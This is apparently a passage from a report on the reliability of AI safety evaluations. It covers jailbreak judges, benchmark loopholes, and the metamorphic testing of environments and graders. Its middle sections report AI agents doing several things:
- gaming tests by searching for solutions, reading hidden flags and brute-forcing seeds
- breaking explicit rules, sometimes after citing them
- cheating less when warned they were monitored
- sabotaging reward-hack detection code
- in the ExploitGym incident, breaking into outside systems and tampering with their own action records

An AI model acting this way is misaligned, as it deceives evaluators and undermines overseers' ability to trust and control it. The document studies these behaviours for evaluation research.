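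Different judges can turn the same answers into completely different safety results. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four of them on 596 answers with human labels. One was the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, and the other three were small general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that people had labelled about 45% of the answers harmful. They also imply the attack success rate that each judge would have reported:

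| Judge | Share of flags that were correct | Share of harmful answers caught | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A tester who used the smallest Qwen model as the judge would have concluded that the attacks almost never worked. The model's precision would not have raised suspicion, since nearly nine in ten of its flags were right. Its accuracy was 57%, only slightly better than the roughly 55% that a judge would have scored by passing every answer. Larger and newer models are likely to be better judges, but the results for the three small ones give little indication of how much better.

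The trade-off between the two errors also appears in *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of jailbreaks spread over several conversation turns. Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT model made this mistake far less often but agreed less with human labels overall. The choice of grader therefore affects whether the safety score is too low or too high.

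Some of the disagreement comes from decisions that no judge can make on its own, such as what counts as a successful jailbreak. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six evaluators and counts a jailbreak as successful even if the model gives only some of the harmful content. A tester who counted these partial jailbreaks as failures would get a lower attack success rate from the same answers. That choice would be just as defensible, provided that the judge and the people checking it used the same rule.

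The study also avoids grading errors caused by refusals, because its judge model lacks the usual safety training. An ordinary model sometimes refuses to grade harmful text. If the harness then treats the missing verdict as "not harmful", the most harmful answers are the most likely to pass.

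## Loopholes in the test, and what exploiting them says about the agent

Most of the faults described so far distort a result whatever the agent does. A loophole is a fault that the agent can use to earn the score without doing the task. When an agent does this, the score no longer measures how well it performs the task, but the exploit may provide some evidence about the agent. Evaluators disagree about how much weight to give that evidence.

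### How a test gives away its answer

Most tests contain their own answers, such as a secret string, a file of correct labels or the output of a reference program, because the grader needs something to compare the agent's work with. Developers have to keep these answers out of the agent's reach. This is difficult when the agent can run programs, since it can then list files, read settings, open web pages and alter the machine it works on.

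CAISI, the government testing body that repaired AgentDojo, is part of the US standards agency NIST. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), NIST distinguishes two risks. In solution contamination, an agent finds information that gives away the solution, which undermines task validity. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring code without doing what the designers wanted, which undermines outcome validity.

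Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks and found both kinds. Some leaks were leftover files. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the agent's workspace still held the official repair and the hidden tests, so the agent submitted the repair and used the tests to confirm that it worked. In a task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, the agent has to produce the smallest neural network that can classify positions in a board game. The task's setup script writes the correct test labels into a folder that the agent can read, so a program with no network could return those labels and get the best possible score.

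Other tests can be exploited because they are predictable. Shao and colleagues built a probe in which an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The payoffs came from a random-number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. The agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced its first observation, and could then calculate the best choice every time. It scored a perfect 1.0, against about 0.4 for an honest strategy.

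Reused state causes similar problems. One speed test warmed up a program on some inputs and then timed it on the same inputs. An agent stored the results during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results is a standard programming technique, so a reviewer who read only the submitted code might have seen nothing wrong.

Repeated feedback can also reveal an answer. Shao and colleagues describe a case from another benchmark, EdgeBench, in which an agent reconstructed the hidden targets from error messages over more than 400 submissions. If a task comes from a public competition or code repository, an agent with internet access may also be able to find a published solution.

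### How many tests have loopholes

Shao and colleagues found shortcuts in 24 of AutoLab's 36 tasks. In 11, the weakness was in the evaluation pipeline, as with the reused inputs. In eight, the agent could read hidden state, such as test labels or settings it was supposed to infer. Four had publicly known answers, and one had a predictable structure. Developers could close most of the shortcuts in the first two groups with ordinary precautions, such as keeping answers on a separate grading machine and generating new inputs for each timed run.

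The paper's abstract reports "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, but the detailed results show only that shortcuts existed in those tasks, not that agents used them. In one task, for example, the agent had to write a fast program that matches records from two tables. It could have read the expected number of matches and returned it immediately, but it wrote a program that did the matching. The agent also did the work honestly on a sorting task with reused inputs.

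Shao and colleagues measure the damage from a shortcut by subtracting the score without it from the score with it. They had comparable scores for only five cases, where the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1, so this range is weak evidence about a typical loophole. The largest difference came from an agent that exploited nothing. It was supposed to summarise a book chapter but stopped after reading it, and the benchmark WildClawBench gave the empty submission full marks, even though the benchmark's own validity check had marked it as invalid.

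Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, searched for loopholes more aggressively. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which an agent works through a computer's command line, and told the agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second, more thorough round, they confirmed loopholes in 331 tasks, or 18%. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), which uses automated attacks to find and repair such loopholes, reports 323 exploitable environments in the dataset.

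Of the 3,632 successful exploits, 2,243 included a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic, and most did not require the agent to break into anything. In 428, the agent replaced or altered system programs, which is much harder to mistake for an honest attempt.

Because Bercovich and colleagues told the agents to look for loopholes, the dataset shows what agents can exploit, not what they are inclined to exploit. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its second-round runs, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 may have been more reluctant to cheat, or it may have found honest solutions easier than loopholes. If it was reluctant, it was also disobeying its instructions, so it isn't obvious which model behaved best.

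### What 22 models did on Cybench

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles from public competitions. In each one, the agent has to find a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a weakness in a program or breaking a code. Developers use Cybench to judge how dangerous a model might be in the hands of an attacker. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave pass rates near 100% and called the benchmark saturated.

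In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty puzzles. They gave every agent a web-search tool and ran each model under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. They excluded 23 runs in which Grok 4.20 had barely acted. They counted a run as cheating if the agent searched for published solutions or tried to read the flag or the grading files in the sandbox. To find these runs, they used a judge model, a program that searched for suspicious commands, and human review.

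When the instructions didn't mention cheating, agents passed in 210 of 506 runs (41.5%). They cheated in 78 of those passes (37.1%), leaving 132 honest solutions, or 26.1% of all runs. Including failed attempts, agents tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs. Every model tried to cheat at least once except DeepSeek-R1-0528, which passed no puzzles.

Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found very little cheating. NIST examined older models on all 40 puzzles and found that GPT-5 had taken three solutions from the internet and o3 had taken one, about 0.3% of the logs. In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

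Part of the difference arises because NIST included failed runs in its denominator and Dreadnode did not. With failed runs included, Dreadnode's result is 78 out of 506, or 15.4%, still about 50 times as high. Kouremetis and colleagues also point out that they counted failed attempts, but this can't explain the gap between 3.4% and 37.1%, since both are shares of successful runs.

The rest of the gap probably has several causes. Dreadnode tested newer models and gave them a ready-made search tool. It also defined cheating more broadly, counting any search that named the puzzle or the competition, even if the agent never downloaded a solution. And it set no rule against cheating in these runs, while other evaluations may have had one by default. The missing rule seems to matter a great deal, since only 5.9% of passes involved cheating under Dreadnode's strictest instructions, not far from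 the earlier 3.4%.

The gap between 41.5% and 26.1% probably overstates how much cheating inflated the scores, because an agent that looked up an answer might have been able to find it honestly. When Dreadnode told two of the models not to cheat, they honestly solved about as many puzzles as they had originally passed. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles without the rule, only eight of them honestly, and solved 20 honestly with it. GPT-5.4, whose score Kouremetis and colleagues describe as inflated fivefold, went from ten passes, two of them honest, to nine honest solutions.

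Across all the models, the share of runs solved honestly rose to 34.4% under the strictest instructions. Compared with that figure, cheating had inflated the original pass rate by about 7 points instead of 15. This estimate is also rough, because each model tried each puzzle only once per set of instructions, so a difference of up to four puzzles for a single model may be chance. Agents may also have memorized solutions published years ago, which an audit of their searches wouldn't catch.

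### Two readings of an exploited loophole

According to one view, an exploited loophole spoils the score but reveals little about the agent's character. NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended and doesn't try to establish whether the model understood that intention. It treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as an important but separate issue.

An AutoLab task shows why this separation makes sense. The task is to produce a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 16 numbers in order, with as few comparisons as possible. The agent submitted the best known design, which is public and has 60 comparisons, and received full marks. The result doesn't show whether the agent can search for a good design. But an engineer who needed such a network would also have looked it up, and nothing in the audit suggests that the agent thought it was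 doing something wrong.

The other view is that exploitation is direct evidence of how an agent treats rules. In a blog post about the Dreadnode study, Kouremetis argues that an agent that searches for solutions on every task has a very different disposition from one that never searches, even if most of the searches fail. He therefore counts failed attempts, even though they don't affect the score.

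In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations and warns that the same behaviour could spoil a measurement in a test and cause harm in real use. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, when AISI asked models about their cheating, they admitted less than half the time that it was impermissible.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the agent broke a rule. Dreadnode's first set of runs can't settle that, because the agents had a search tool and weren't told not to use it to find solutions. The 37.1% figure therefore shows that the test failed to measure unaided skill, but it is weak evidence of disobedience.

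### What happened when testers forbade cheating

In its second set of instructions, Dreadnode told agents to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the sandbox. The share of runs with attempted cheating fell from 33.0% to 18.6%. In the third set, Dreadnode listed the forbidden actions in more detail and warned agents that the evaluation was monitored and that any violation would mean automatic failure. The share then fell to 8.5%.

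Cheating fell by almost half after a plain prohibition and by about three quarters after the stricter one. A rule should have made little difference if the agents had cheated because they were indifferent to rules. Much of the original cheating therefore seems to have happened because no rule prohibited it, as the measurement view would predict.

But the drop could also be a response to the threat of failure, which the strictest instructions combined with a clearer rule. That threat would give even an agent that was only maximizing its score a reason to stop. Dreadnode didn't test the detailed list without the threat, so the experiment can't show whether the agent was following the rule or avoiding failure. If an agent behaves well only when it expects to be watched, it is less trustworthy than the 8.5% suggests.

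The cheating that remained is better evidence for the character view. It occurred in 43 of 506 runs despite an explicit prohibition, and in seven of those the agent referred to the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Agents also changed their methods. Runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents probed the sandbox for flags or grading files rose from 15 to 20, and seven models did this only after the strict warning. These numbers are small, so some of the shift may be chance.

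The instructions also changed which models looked bad. Without a rule, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 15 of 23 puzzles, more than any other model, and Grok 4.20 tried on 12. Under the strictest instructions, Opus 4.8 never tried, while Grok 4.20 still tried on 10. A tester who judged their character from the first runs would have ranked them in the wrong order, at least on obedience to an explicit rule.

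For the same reason, a single cheating rate for a model means little without the test conditions. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 56.5%, 30.4% or 8.7% of Dreadnode's runs, depending on the instructions. It cheated in 14.1% of AISI's tests, where each task had clear rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

In a similar experiment, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks so that no honest program could pass. Every pass therefore violates the specification, so researchers do not have to decide what counts as cheating. According to Kouremetis and colleagues' summary of the results, stricter instructions reduced cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%.

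### Loopholes planted on purpose

Auditors usually have to find a loophole and then decide whether the agent used it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) removed most of that uncertainty by planting loopholes deliberately. They gave agents a simulated file system to use while playing 21 text-based games, and put four kinds of loophole in it. In some single-player games, the agent could open a hidden file with the answer or exploit a mistake in the game's source code. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's instructions or add text to what the opponent would see. The program recorded each of these actions automatically, so the researchers didn't need a judge model.

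They tested 12 models, each in five sequences of three games per environment, and counted how many sequences contained at least one exploit. The average was 17.2%, but it varied greatly with the type of loophole:

| Model | Opened the hidden answer | Exploited the planted bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Altered what the opponent saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
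| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of 12 models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the planted bug less than any other model but was by far the most likely to tamper with its opponent's input. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never touched its opponent's files but exploited the bug in more than a third of sequences. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another. Even if exploiting a bug reveals something about a model's character, a tester therefore can't generalise from one loophole.

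Automatic detection shows what the agent did, but not whether it thought the action was wrong. The program flags any agent that opens the answer file, even if the agent was exploring and never used the answer. In a game that comes with a file system, an agent could also reasonably assume that looking through the files is part of playing.

Roth and colleagues partly tested this by changing the instructions for five models in three single-player games. The models cheated less when told to follow the rules, and less still when explicitly forbidden to hack or behave in unintended ways, but the rate didn't fall to zero. This matches Dreadnode's result from a very different setting, and it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of each run. Telling agents in these games that they would be replaced if they lost hardly changed the rate, and Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less under pressure.

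When Roth and colleagues made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle and adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, most models exploited the loopholes more often. An agent may therefore cheat more in a test whose tasks are too hard or impossible than it would on ordinary work.

They also report that cheating is "addictive", because agents that exploited a loophole in one game of Wordle almost always did so again. But the agents remembered earlier games, so they already knew where the answer was. Repeated use shows that they didn't treat the first time as a mistake, but not that cheating made them more willing to cheat in other ways.

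A tester can only list loopholes that someone has already found. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) studies this limitation with planted solution files and readable tests in 89 command-line tasks. Its instructions range from a general request not to hack to more specific clues about the loophole.

### Whether learning to exploit bugs spreads

The character view would be stronger if exploiting bugs went together with other misconduct. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether exploiting bugs can cause other misconduct. They told a model about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models and where those methods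 worked.

As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also became more likely to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

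Exploiting a bug in a training environment can change the agent as well as distort its score, and correcting the score afterwards doesn't undo the change to the agent.

The same study also complicates the character view. The researchers repeated the training with instructions that presented cheating as acceptable in that setting, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. A model that exploits a loophole therefore may or may not misbehave widely in other ways, and this seems to depend more on what it learned about whether cheating was allowed than on the exploit itself.

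The experiment also doesn't show that an agent caught exploiting a bug in a test is likely to sabotage code. The researchers deliberately taught the model how to cheat and then repeatedly rewarded it for cheating, whereas a single exploit in a test involves no such training. The exploit is more worrying if the developer trained the agent in environments with the same bug, because training may have reinforced it.

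### The defects in ExploitGym

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into outside systems. In the benchmark, an agent is given a known software vulnerability and must turn it into a working attack and retrieve a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines how much the test itself contributed to the break-ins.

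Many of the tasks lacked task validity. The benchmark's developers estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended vulnerability. They included these programs unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a vulnerability is exploitable. An honest agent could only fail those tasks, so any pass would have been a false positive.

OpenAI's version also lacked outcome validity. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a run succeeds only if the agent submits the correct flag and a second agent reads the record of the run and confirms that the first one used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed with a flag obtained any other way. Agents were still told in the instructions to use only the intended vulnerability and that other approaches would fail.

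The agents had read the paper and believed that the second check was in place. Many responded by looking for ways to make a forbidden solution appear legitimate, including tampering with the records of their own actions. The threat of detection in Dreadnode's instructions may have reduced cheating, but here the expectation of a check gave agents a reason to hide their cheating.

METR attributes part of the behaviour to these defects. It concludes that impossible tasks drive agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and that the agents were interested in altering records because they expected a check. This fits Roth and colleagues' finding that cheating increases with difficulty. METR also mentions conditions other than task defects, such as the very large number of agents running at once and the long budgets some of them had.

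The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for another route, but they don't fully explain the agents' behaviour or make a forbidden route permissible. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and METR found that about 1,200 took part in the unauthorised cooperation that led to the attack. If a third of the tasks were impossible, most agents that received one didn't join in, although many may have lacked the time or never discovered that they could. METR also found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

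These agents had an explicit rule, often acknowledged it, and broke it anyway, so the incident is much better evidence of how they treated rules than a web search in Dreadnode's first set of runs is. It is unknown how much of the behaviour would have remained in a repaired test. METR didn't estimate this, and it couldn't run the main model on solvable tasks to find out because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident.

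## Testing by relations between runs (metamorphic testing)

People found many of the bugs described so far by chance, when they watched a game, read a transcript or wondered why 84 numbers were always zero. It would be more systematic to run the environment thousands of times and compare each result with the correct one, but nobody knows the correct result of most runs.

### Testing without the right answer

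A test oracle is whatever tells a tester the correct output of a program. DeepMind's island board has an oracle for a single run, where the robot should score 46 if it moves down three times and then left. An arbitrary 500-step episode of a cyber-defence contest has no such oracle. The correct score is whatever a simulator without bugs would calculate, but the only simulator available is the one that may have bugs. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

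Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. If the program gives two different distances, the tester can tell it has a bug without knowing the correct distance.

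Chen and colleagues' method also uses tests that a program has passed. They describe a faulty program that looks up numbers in a sorted list. It correctly finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. But when they then search for 18 and 40, the neighbours of 25, the program reports that neither is in the list.

A metamorphic relation is a rule that says how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, give a formal definition for a program $P$ and any two inputs $x$ and $y$:

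$$r_i(x, y) \implies r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

Here $r_i$ describes how the inputs are related (the start and end of the route are swapped), and $r_o$ describes how the outputs must be related (the distances are equal). If a correct program must satisfy the relation, one violation proves the program has a bug. Even if every test passes, the program may still have a bug that the relation can't reveal.

### A hazard in column 0

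Suppose a robot moves on a 5×5 grid with columns numbered 0 to 4, and each step onto a hazard should cost 1. The programmer started a loop at 1 instead of 0, so the cost code never checks column 0.

The tester puts a hazard in row 2, column 0, starts the robot in the middle of the grid and has a script move it left twice. The recorded cost is 0, so the run looks safe. The tester then mirrors everything, so that column $c$ becomes column $4 - c$ and left becomes right.

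| Run | Hazard | Moves | Recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Row 2, column 0 | Left, left | 0 |
| Mirror image | Row 2, column 4 | Right, right | 1 |

Mirroring the map shouldn't change the cost, but the two numbers differ, which exposes the bug. The tester didn't have to work out either cost beforehand, so a program could generate thousands of these pairs from random maps and moves. Someone still has to read the code to determine which cost is wrong.

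A little algebra shows which bugs the mirror test can find. Let $C(x)$ be the recorded cost of run $x$, $C^*(x)$ the correct cost, $e(x) = C(x) - C^*(x)$ the error, and $Mx$ the mirrored run. Since $C^*(x) = C^*(Mx)$,

$$C(x) - C(Mx) = e(x) - e(Mx)$$

The test can therefore reveal only errors that affect a run and its mirror image differently. If the code skipped columns 0 and 4, both runs would have a cost of 0 and the test would pass. It would also pass if the code skipped only column 2, which mirroring leaves in place. Rotating the grid by a quarter turn would expose that bug, because it moves every cell of column 2 except the centre into another column.

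Symmetry tests can't detect a cost that is zero everywhere, because the mirrored and rotated runs also cost 0 and so match the original. The humanoid robot's contact cost in Gymnasium, which was always zero in version 4, would have passed all such tests. A single scripted collision with a known cost would have exposed the bug.

### Relations for safety tests

Every relation rests on an assumption about the environment. If the assumption is false, the test raises a false alarm about correct code.

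| Relation | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Mirroring or rotating the map and the moves leaves the cost unchanged | The rules treat all directions alike |
| Adding a hazard never lowers the cost | The robot makes the same moves, and the hazard neither blocks it nor ends the episode |
| Results converge as the time step gets smaller | The motion is not chaotic |
| Repeating the same moves after a reset gives the same result | Both runs use the same random numbers |
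| Renaming a file, account or tool leaves the verdict unchanged | The name has no meaning of its own, and the new name appears everywhere |
| Paraphrasing a text leaves the judge's verdict unchanged | The paraphrase has the same meaning |

DeepMind's ring-shaped track breaks the symmetry assumption because its performance function counts clockwise steps. In the mirror image of a perfect run, the agent goes counter-clockwise and correctly scores −100 instead of 100. The assumption about added hazards fails if the added hazard is a pit that ends the run. A robot that used to cross three puddles, at a cost of 1 each, now falls into the pit before it reaches them, and its cost drops from 3 to 1.

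The time-step relation would expose the energy error in Euler's method described earlier. Shortening the steps from 10 to 5 milliseconds cuts the fast-swinging weight's energy growth from a factor of 33 per second to 5.9, and 1-millisecond steps cut it to 1.4. Results that depend so heavily on the step size can't be right at 10 milliseconds. However, this relation can't reveal a wrong constant, such as an incorrect spring stiffness, because the simulation would still converge, but on the wrong motion.

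Simple repetition would have exposed several bugs in published software. In Gymnasium 1.3, a tester who ran the same episode repeatedly in two copies of an environment would have seen totals of 15 and then 14. Repetition is harder if the environment is random, as on the tomato board, where plants dry out by chance. Mirroring that board could change which random number each plant receives, so the two runs could differ even if the code were correct. The tester can mirror the random numbers too, or compare averages over many runs. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 5% and 6% requires about 8,000 runs of each version.

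A tester who renames something in the environment also has to rename it in the recorded actions. Otherwise correct solutions will fail, as they did when attack text overwrote AgentDojo's Slack channel names.

### Fuzzing physics engines

Physics provides relations that don't depend on any particular task. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) uses a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of inputs in search of errors, to test four physics engines: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. Its main relation is that two different starting states can't lead to the same final state under the same forces.

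PHYFU looks for violations by changing a starting state slightly, then using the engine's gradients to adjust it until the final state matches the original final state. These gradients are the engine's calculation of how the final state depends on the starting state. The simulation is wrong if the final states match but the starting states still differ, and the gradients are wrong if they can't make the final states match.

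Xiao and colleagues generated 10,000 inputs in each of eight setups and found 5,932 that produced errors, though many of these may share a cause. By the time they wrote the paper, they had traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two of them. When several objects collided at once in Nimble, the engine applied each impulse twice and doubled the total momentum. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, so it could miss a brief contact in between. In a safety test, that would cause a missed violation. Many of the other errors affected only the gradients. Such errors can spoil training but don't matter to a tester who just runs the simulation forward.

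The relation holds only in simulated worlds without chaos or friction. With friction, two blocks that start in different places at different speeds can slide to a stop at the same spot, so a correct simulator would violate the relation. This requirement rules out most tests of robots that walk or grip things. The check also needs thresholds for when two states count as the same, which Xiao and colleagues set partly by inspecting results. They regard the 341 errors that showed no obviously wrong pattern as possible false alarms.

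They distinguish fuzzing from metamorphic testing because a fuzzer creates new inputs instead of transforming existing ones. But their forward check is a relation between two runs and, like other such relations, it can hold even when both runs are wrong. An engine with gravity at half strength would pass, since different starting states would still lead to different final states.

### Quantities that should stay constant

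A tester can also compare different moments of the same run. When a weight swings without friction, its height $h$ and speed $v$ change, but its energy per unit of mass, $\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + gh$, where $g$ is the strength of gravity, is a conserved quantity, meaning it stays the same. If it drifts, the simulation has an error, even if nobody knows where the weight should be. A constraint is an equation that must hold at every moment, such as $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ for a joint at angle $\theta$.

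*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) uses such equations to locate bugs. The program measures how far a run departs from each equation and compares the result with runs from a trusted version of the simulator. Each equation describes one part of the physics, so the one that fails shows where to look. For some faults, a second stage works out the energy formula that the faulty simulator follows and identifies the wrong constant, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0.

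They inserted 15 faults into two simulated tasks, Acrobot (a pendulum with two links) and Reacher (a two-jointed arm). Seven faults were wrong constants, two were errors in the equations of motion, two were numerical errors, and four scrambled what the agent observes. With no noise in the observations, the program located all 15 faults, identified all seven wrong constants, and reported no faults in two correct versions. With a small amount of noise, it located 12 of the 15 faults and identified two of the seven constants. Noise matters less in a simulator than with a real robot, because a tester can usually read exact values from the simulator.

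A simpler method also detected all 15 faults, with or without noise, by starting the trusted and faulty versions in the same state and measuring how far apart they ended up. It couldn't identify which part of the physics was wrong. The equations are therefore more useful for diagnosis than for detection, and both methods need a trusted version.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael ran this experiment on their own reimplementation of the two tasks because they needed to vary the time step. At the 0.2-second step that Gymnasium uses for Acrobot, the energy drifts so much by itself that even a 30% error in a constant goes unnoticed. At 0.05 seconds, the program located errors as small as 0.1%. The method found no usable equations for the walking and running robots Hopper and HalfCheetah, and it doesn't cover tasks with a lot of contact.

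The researchers also compared 350 pairs of published releases across 11 environments and found no evidence that the simulated physics had changed. In 275 pairs, the results were bit-for-bit identical. This shows that the physics was stable, not that it was correct, because a bug shared by both releases would produce no difference. The audit covered only the physics, so it does not conflict with the reward and cost bugs that the Farama Foundation fixed over the same years.

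The equations did reveal an inconsistency in Reacher that no comparison of releases would have shown. The agent observes both the angles of the arm's joints and the position of its fingertip. The angles determine where the fingertip is, so the two should agree, but they differed by about six billionths. The code read the angles after each physics step but took the fingertip position from a stage inside the step. Adding one line to recalculate the position almost eliminated the mismatch. The error is too small to change anyone's results, but it was present in all six installed configurations that the researchers checked.

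Watching whether agents learn would be a poor substitute for these checks. In another experiment, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave Acrobot agents a bonus based on the pendulum's energy. Agents learned about as fast when the bonus came from a model with double the correct mass as when it came from the correct formula.

### Is the agent or the environment at fault?

Most metamorphic testing in reinforcement learning looks for faults in the agent and assumes the environment is correct. Gross and colleagues applied a method by Eniser and others (2022) to Cart Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The method reports a bug if the agent succeeds from a difficult starting position but fails from an easier one, which in this case means the pole starts closer to vertical. It found more than 100 such pairs of starting positions, and the researchers suggest retraining or repairing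 the agent.

The failures alone don't show a fault in the agent, because an environment that wrongly ended some episodes when the pole was nearly upright would produce the same pattern. Cart Pole is so simple and widely used that the agent is the more likely cause, but the relation itself may not always hold. If the pole is already swinging back towards vertical, starting it closer to vertical can make it harder to balance.

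Other studies make the same assumption. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, take rules that a Pac-Man agent follows in one direction and make it follow them in others. If its reward rises, they conclude that the agent had a weakness, but this conclusion is right only if the environment calculates rewards correctly. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents, which should produce the same final state, such as a booked meeting, however the user words the request. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) uses relations to examine how a robot carries out a task, alongside the usual check of whether it succeeded.

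A tester who trusts the environment may fix the wrong thing. An agent trained on the grid with the faulty cost code would learn that hazards in column 0 carry no cost. In testing, the agent would then avoid hazards on the right but not on the left. The tester might blame the agent and retrain it, but retraining on the same grid would teach it the same thing.

To test the environment, the tester has to remove the agent's choices from the comparison by recording the actions from one run, transforming them along with the map, and replaying them without querying the agent. If the states, observations, costs or verdicts then don't match, the fault is in the environment or in the relation. If they all match but the agent behaves differently when it chooses its own actions again, the agent is the more likely cause. The same approach works for a language-model agent, with recorded tool calls instead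 of moves.

The standard for passing is also stricter for a cost function than for an agent. An agent may do worse on a mirrored map simply because it has seen fewer maps like it, and a developer may accept that. But if a cost function is supposed to be symmetric, a single confirmed violation is a bug.

### Tool arguments that have no effect

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested the environments of language-model agents directly by comparing what tools did with how they were described. One of their rules, which they describe as a metamorphic relation in all but name, is that changing an argument the agent passes to a tool must change the resulting state if the tool's description indicates that the argument matters.

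AgentDojo's car-rental tool breaks this rule because it accepts an end time and repeats it in the confirmation message but doesn't store it. A grader that relied on the stored reservation couldn't distinguish a one-day rental from a month-long one. Across four benchmarks, the team examined 34 tools that are meant to change something and confirmed seven defects.

They found another problem in MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system, by reading its code. When an agent submits a change to a patient's record, the system reports success but doesn't change the record. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but the agent isn't told. The grader checks only the agent's request and the success message, not the record. A simple relation would expose the mismatch, since reading a record before and after a successful change should give different results.

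Even the right relation will miss a bug that no test input triggers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues deliberately inserted defects, their checker missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses they scored, one of their rules covered the defect, but no test call exposed it. The two real defects they found in τ²-bench may also have had little effect on its published scores, because none of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers either one.

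### Relations for graders and model judges

Graders are programs too, so the same approach applies to them. A tester can take a finished run, change something that shouldn't matter, and see whether the verdict changes.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, varied the judge's instructions but kept the definition of harm the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests under 12 sets of instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Some sets differed only in wording. In one such group, the rate was 15.3% with a set that described the judge as a "senior AI safety evaluator" and 33.3% with one that described it as a "seasoned content safety specialist" and had other small changes of phrasing.

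At least some of these verdicts must be wrong, but the experiment can't show which, because Zhang had no human labels. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. People might also disagree about whether a paraphrased song lyric is harmful. The rate for chemical and biological requests varied by 4.3 points, which is still large compared with its average of 5.5%.

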